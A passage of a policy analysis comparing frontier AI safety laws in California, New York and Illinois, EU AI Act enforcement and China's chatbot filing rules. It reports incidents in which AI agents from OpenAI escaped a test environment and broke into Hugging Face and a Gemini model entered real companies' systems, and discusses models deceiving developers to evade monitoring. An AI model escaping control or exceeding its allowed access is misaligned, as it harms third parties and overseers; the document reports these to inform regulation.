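California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and would have required them to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 put those recommendations into law, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls it a "weaker sequel". One draft of SB 53 also required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final law requires no audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats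 New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

New York's bill lost much the same provisions. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California and New York now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

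The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois entries are based on the text the state Senate passed.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
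| Large developers | More than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
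| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large, whereas fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of turnover. Ten violations could cost a developer $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois. The penalty clauses also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no penalty under them if it fails to do so.

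New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and officials can't reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A developer that operates without one risks a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs. The New York office, unlike its California counterpart, can write rules that require more reporting as the technology changes.

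### One model under SB 53

California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning as well as for initial training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the law's threshold of 10^26, and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model. A developer that intends to exceed the threshold comes under the law when it starts training.

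The developer has to publish on its website a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it deals with the risk that a model it uses internally gets around human oversight. The law doesn't set standards for these subjects, so the developer decides which capabilities are too dangerous and how strong the safeguards have to be.

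Months before release, the developer's engineers start using the model to write code. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from this internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. New York and Illinois let a developer change the schedule only if officials agree. In all three states the summaries are confidential, and officials receive the company's conclusions but not its test results or the model.

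The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Because this developer is large, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. There is no waiting period, so the developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

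A limited release counts as deployment, but giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing does not. The developer would therefore have to publish a report before giving the model to 100 selected customers, but not before giving it to government testers.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general would not have to show that a statement was likely to affect consumers' choices, which the Federal Trade Commission must show in a deception case.

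### Critical safety incidents

After release, developers' main duty is to report critical safety incidents. SB 53 defines these partly in terms of "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

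Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

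The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 does not seem to fit any of the first three. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and no known estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion.

The fourth is harder to rule out. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), the models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied the test environment with software packages. This got around one of OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a flaw is not obviously deception. OpenAI could add that it was testing hacking skills at the time. The state could answer that the test was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, not an escape from OpenAI's own network, but it would still have to show that the escape demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

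SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also concludes that the law did not cover the breach, and reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, 15 days after it linked its agents to the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' involvement.

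No report to the state is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI sent none, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined summaries each year, so readers may not be able to tell whether they include a particular breach.

New York and Illinois copied the definition, so the gap exists there too. Most of the definition doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a company and copies its files without injuring anyone. But a regulator trying to prevent something worse would most want to know about such near misses.

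OpenAI has proposed closing part of the gap. On 22 August it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The first request closely matches the Hugging Face breach, but its published wording would require developers to watch for such incidents without clearly requiring them to report what they find.

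OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53 may not be a clear reversal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that OpenAI had opposed the law, but Engadget dates the opposition to 2024, when the bill under debate was SB 1047. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and did not name SB 53.

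### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation that a developer broke its own framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work) for a model at that level. The group said that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

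OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company did not believe the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. The Midas Project disputed that the wording was ambiguous and questioned whether OpenAI had enough evidence that the model lacked this autonomy.

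OpenAI's reading is possible, but a safety rule is of limited use if its author explains what it means only when a product is ready. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation and has announced no case over the release. The Midas Project can't sue for the penalty because SB 53 allows only the attorney general to do so.

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. The attorney general's November suit over the Hugging Face breach relies on older laws, which let him argue that OpenAI had endangered people. Under SB 53, he would have had to identify a missing report, a false statement or a broken commitment in the company's framework.

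Employees may be better placed than outsiders to notice when a developer breaks a commitment. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees whose work includes managing the risk of critical incidents, though California's general whistleblower law also protects others. Illinois has similar rules. Both states require an anonymous channel with monthly updates to the employee, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's version as an advance on California's. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

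### Audits in Illinois, and who may do them

The Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, because outsiders can't otherwise see whether a company follows its framework. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

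Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor's report says whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any significant departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

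In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, an auditor could have read OpenAI's internal discussion of what its framework required and checked the evidence on the model's autonomy. A yearly audit might have come months after the release, but the company would have known that an auditor would look. The audit requirement is a much firmer duty than the external evaluation in the White House accord.

The audit checks only whether the developer meets the Act's requirements, including those in the framework the developer wrote. If that framework allows the release of a model that gives detailed help with a pathogen, and the developer follows its procedure, the auditor can report full compliance. State officials also receive the redacted report, so they may know less than the auditor about the problems it found.

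Illinois requires auditors to be competent but does not license or inspect them. Two California bills address that problem. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits.

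The proposed register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors but gives developers no reason to hire an auditor. The proposed legal protection gives developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, and perhaps to look for the most lenient organisation that can issue one. Unless the attorney general had supervised the certifiers closely, injured people would have lost part of their own legal protection in exchange for a weak inspection.

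### Washington's attempt to override the states

SB 53 immediately became "a top target in Washington", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which is meant to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter federal policy. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The list was to include laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the administration could try to argue that SB 53 is one of them. National Law Review notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a few days after the order.

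An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override state laws by statute, an agency can sometimes do so if Congress has given it the power, and a court can strike down a law that violates the Constitution. The order tried to start all three processes. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state rules, although the commission regulates telephone and broadcasting companies and its authority over AI models is doubtful.

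The Justice Department could argue in court that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, since a developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even though most of the farms affected were in other states. It is also harder to make against SB 53, which doesn't require a developer to change its model for California.

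The free-speech argument is more likely to succeed. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The judges thought the state was forcing companies to take positions on controversial subjects. Safety frameworks are more technical, and courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about themselves, but a company's view of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is an opinion. If a court objected, it might strike down the requirement to publish risk assessments and leave the requirement to report incidents confidentially in place.

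Companies can also challenge state laws in court. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In August, KPMG (2026) still described a challenge to state laws under the executive order as possible.

By early November 2026, Congress had not passed a federal law to replace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed. In 2026 the White House, in its National Policy Framework for AI, again asked Congress to override state laws it considered burdensome.

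The three states have prepared for possible federal rules. California and New York can let developers meet the state incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its Act only if the federal rules also required equivalent independent audits. KPMG finds it unclear whether these clauses would reduce the risk of a legal challenge.

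The longer Congress waits, the more companies will have adapted to the state laws. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and KPMG suggests that the converging state requirements could become a de facto national standard. Diario TI reports that OpenAI now supports this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism". This convergence weakens the complaint that developers face 50 conflicting sets of rules, at least for frontier safety. The remaining differences, such as deadlines of 72 hours in one state and 15 days in another, are easy to manage because a developer that meets the stricter deadline also meets the other.

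### When a published promise becomes enforceable

Critics object that these laws make developers keep only the promises they choose to make. A developer can breach a promise to stop training under certain conditions but probably can't breach a promise to "consider appropriate measures", so a cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer wording. Even a specific promise may not last, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer could loosen a safeguard and release a model weeks before telling the public.

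In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and said that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later it removed the unconditional pledge to pause from the voluntary policy. California had no obvious way to enforce that pledge because it was not in the document the law covers.

Defenders of the laws reply that they give written commitments legal force. The attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework without proving that anyone was injured or deceived. The framework must also address all ten required subjects, including internal use and the security of model weights, and the company must publicly explain every material change. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with structured transparency and gathering evidence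 for later regulation. Lawmakers who want to set a minimum standard in 2028 will be able to compare several years of frameworks and see which safeguards careful companies considered practical.

The defenders are right that the laws add something. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project would have had no text to quote against OpenAI without a published framework. But the laws' effect depends heavily on precise wording and on an official who is willing to test it in court. Legislators could improve both without deciding how safe a model must be, by providing that a weaker framework takes effect only after publication and that ambiguous commitments count against the company that wrote them. Developers might respond by promising less, so a state that wants stronger safeguards will eventually have to set minimum requirements itself.

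## The European Union's AI Office

California, New York and Illinois require a developer to write a safety plan and follow it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models create. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers several rounds of questions, but it had not fined any of them or restricted a model.

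### Duties for every model, and more for the largest

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider that releases its model under an open licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

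Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies only above 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would come under the strictest European rules but not California's. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below it if the model's abilities warrant it.

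Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that has reserved the chips for such a training run knows this before the run starts, so the AI Office can learn of a frontier model months before the public does. No federal agency in the United States has had a comparable right to notice since President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110.

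Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The Act states them in a few lines, and a separate Code of Practice gives the details.

| Extra duty under Article 55 | What the Code of Practice adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including organised attempts to make it misbehave | Tests for four named risks, in most cases with outside evaluators |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Risk levels set in advance, with safeguards for each |
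| Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protect the model and its hardware against cyber threats | Defences against theft of the weights, by insiders as well as outsiders |

### A framework and a report on each model

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets its legal duties, which apply whether or not it signs.

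The safety chapter calls for two main documents. The first is a framework that covers all of a developer's systemic-risk models. It explains how the company identifies and measures risks, which must always include loss of human control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company defines levels based on what a model can do and states which safeguards it needs at each level. In cyber security, for example, a lower level might cover a model that can exploit published software flaws, and a higher one a model that can find new flaws by itself.

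The second document is a report on each model, which the developer gives to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report covers the test results, the safeguards, any findings from outside evaluators and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. In some cases the developer may submit an interim version and finish the report within 15 working days. The AI Office receives considerably more material than officials in California, who see only the reports a developer publishes and summaries of its internal risk assessments.

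Signatories also promise to develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If tests three weeks before a launch showed that a model had reached the higher cyber level, the company would have to add the stronger safeguards before launch or hold the model back. The promise covers training as well as release, and it resembles the pledge to pause that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. The weakness is that each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

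The Code's incident deadlines are tighter than California's. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. If the five-day limit applied to the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI met it. OpenAI publicly named its models a day after linking them to the Hugging Face attack, and it had already told the Commission. Anthropic published its account about a week after finding its incidents, so it met the limit only if it told the Commission a day or two before publishing.

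OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral all signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also missing from the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories. A company that does not sign has to prove its compliance some other way and can expect more questions. It also gives up a possible advantage if it is fined, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

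### From a question to a recall

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" between staff and developers as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases in which these are not enough.

The first formal power is the request for information under Article 91, which lets the Commission ask for the documents a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

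If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets them evaluate the model themselves or appoint outside experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, allows them to request the model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. Their access may match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. Where the evaluation requires it, they can also make the developer switch off logging of their activity. Otherwise the company could see the test questions and train its next model to answer them well. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, get only the access that developers agree to give them.

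Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to correct a violation of its basic duties, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the provider to reduce that risk. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

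An evaluation followed by a request for mitigation could take months. In emergencies, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and prima facie evidence of a violation. This power is the closest European counterpart to the US Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, though the Commission would have to identify the rule that the developer had broken. The power comes from a procedural regulation that the Commission itself adopted, so a developer would probably ask the EU's courts whether the Act allows it.

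Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. For any company with turnover below €500 million, such as a start-up with €100 million, it is €15 million. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the Act's highest cap, 7% or €35 million, applies only to prohibited uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways.

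The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings before fining it, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission can fine a company for conduct that ended up to five years earlier, according to the rules in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

### Questions to the developers

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's account gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the questions showed the Office expected companies to have their documents ready.

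The first set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered model security, the use of independent evaluators and how the developers monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal dialogues. The Commission has not named the recipients. AFP reported in *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, published by Boursorama, that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and Arab 48 reported that some were Chinese.

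The AI Office then turned to the summer's breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *AI must remain under human direction*. On 14 October in Dublin, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name any company. The Federal Trade Commission sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day.

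Virkkunen had also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office, on 9 October. The panel discussed loss of control and whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, according to the European Commission. The panel can also formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, which can prompt an evaluation.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their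 agents were doing. Even with a short deadline, a reporting duty can't reveal incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would begin a process that can end in a fine, but would not by itself restrict a model, and the Commission could still close the case without a fine.

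Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic have also lost control of tests. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). At the October panel meeting, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the Commission treats the summer's breaches as violations, it will have to open more cases or explain why similar breaches elsewhere were different.

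### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The main issue in the dispute over the summer's breaches is Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release from the Act. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, concluded that the exemption leaves Europeans "unprotected" during those phases. They also regret that the EU dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm.

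Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejects this reading. He says the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

The Act does not say that an escape ends the exemption, so the Commission will need to argue from the text that it does. It could cite the exception for tests in real-world conditions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting in the real world, but OpenAI would reply that it had planned a sealed test, and that an accidental escape did not make it a real-world test.

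A better argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission is thinking along these lines and could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The violation would be the developer's poor preparation, as shown by the break-in. This argument works best for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because the provider's duties for it had clearly begun. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran partly on an unreleased model, for which OpenAI could still rely on the exemption.

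Timing gives the companies another defence. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. OpenAI could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a deficient risk assessment was still in place in August.

### Models that Europeans can't buy

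Most of a provider's duties apply only once it places a model on the EU market. A developer that sells a new model only in the United States for six months can probably wait until the European launch to send the AI Office a report on it. The developer loses sales in a market of about 450 million people while it waits, which is a strong reason not to delay too long, but the model will already have been in use in the United States for those six months.

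The Act is hardest to apply to models that a developer keeps for its own staff. Recital 97, an introductory passage of the Act, says that the rules should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer would cite the exemption, while the Commission would cite the statement on systemic risk. Officials could also argue that a model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products is essential to those products. No court has ruled on these questions, and recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not themselves create duties.

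The Act does not require models to be approved before they reach the market, whereas the FDA must approve high-risk medical devices before they are sold. A developer can give the AI Office its report and release the model the same day, and officials may not finish reading the report for weeks.

Supporters of the European approach can answer that, before release day, officials already know about the largest models from developers' notifications and have discussed tests with the companies during the dialogues. Virkkunen argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and that the Office, advised by the Scientific Panel, can guide companies on how to evaluate a model and how long to spend on it. The threat of interim measures may make companies listen. But a developer that disagrees with the Office about how long to test can still release the model, and it is then up to the Commission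 to act.

Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, gets the extra time, but OpenAI's GPT-5, released five days after the cut-off, does not. All the leading models of late 2026 appeared after the cut-off, so the later deadline does not apply to them. It mainly affects older models that businesses have already built into their products.

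### Reading the developers' homework

So far, the AI Office's knowledge of frontier models has come largely from the companies that make them. Developers write the frameworks, run many of the tests and decide what goes into an incident report. Under Article 92, officials could check this information by evaluating the models directly, but the Commission has not announced an evaluation. In December, its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic.

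The AI Office has few staff to carry out evaluations. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. AFP later put the Office's total staff at around 125. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Benifei thinks the Act correctly anticipated the danger of rogue agents but doubts that the Office has the staff, independence and political support to enforce the law.

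The Commission has tried to get the expertise it lacks from outside. Besides the Scientific Panel, it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It has also invited bids from contractors to help evaluate AI agents. The panel's members have other jobs, and the independence rules require the Commission to consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any model provider in the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so this rule will further reduce the already small number of available experts.

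Regnier calls the Act "fully fit for purpose" and points out that it has already made companies give regulators information. The American government has no equivalent general power over frontier developers. But the planned proceedings will test whether the Commission is willing to go beyond collecting information from American companies. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms, and Bloomberg expects a formal investigation to add to the tension.

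The US government can also limit European officials' access to models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, whose distribution abroad the US government had restricted. Virkkunen promised in June that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary, but an EU official told AFP that the same problem could arise again. If the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using a model and the AI Office demanded access to it, the developer would have to disobey one of them. The Commission could fine the developer for refusing access, and violating American export law can also lead to prison sentences.

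## China's filing and security assessment before release

In China, a company must assess the safety of a general chatbot and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the public. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The CAC, which is both the country's internet regulator and an office of the Communist Party, already policed online news and social media, and its test for chatbots reflects that work.

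### Two filings and a registration

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This phrase covers most general-purpose chatbots because they can influence opinion by discussing almost any topic with the public.

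Rules from 2022, which predate ChatGPT, require the algorithm filing. A company uses a CAC website to describe its algorithm, the algorithm's function and the results of its self-assessment. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2023), both the company that runs an app and the company that supplies the underlying technology must file. Unlike the US Food and Drug Administration, the CAC therefore has direct authority over a model developer even when another firm's name is on the product.

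Regulators also run a separate filing process for generative services, often called the large-model filing, where the security assessment matters most. The company applies through its local CAC office, and the national office completes the filing. An app that only calls a model already on file needs just a local registration. For example, a travel agency whose trip planner sends customers' questions to a filed model registers the planner with the local office.

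Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank's internal assistant therefore needs no filing under the Measures, nor does a coding model used only by its developer's own engineers. Foreign services that reach Chinese users are not exempt. If one doesn't meet the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC direct other authorities to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

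### One chatbot under the current standard

The Measures do not explain how to assess a chatbot. The details are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but it is meant to support the filing process, so an applicant that ignored it would be taking a risk.

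Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a chatbot that answers in text. The assessment would go roughly as follows:

1. Before collecting text from a website or other source, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use that source. It repeats the check on what it has collected.
2. The company filters all its training data. Assessors then read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable, and run software over at least 10% of the data, where the pass mark is 98%.
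3. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk and updates it every month.
4. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and judge the answers by hand. They also run a check of at least 1,000 questions with software. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
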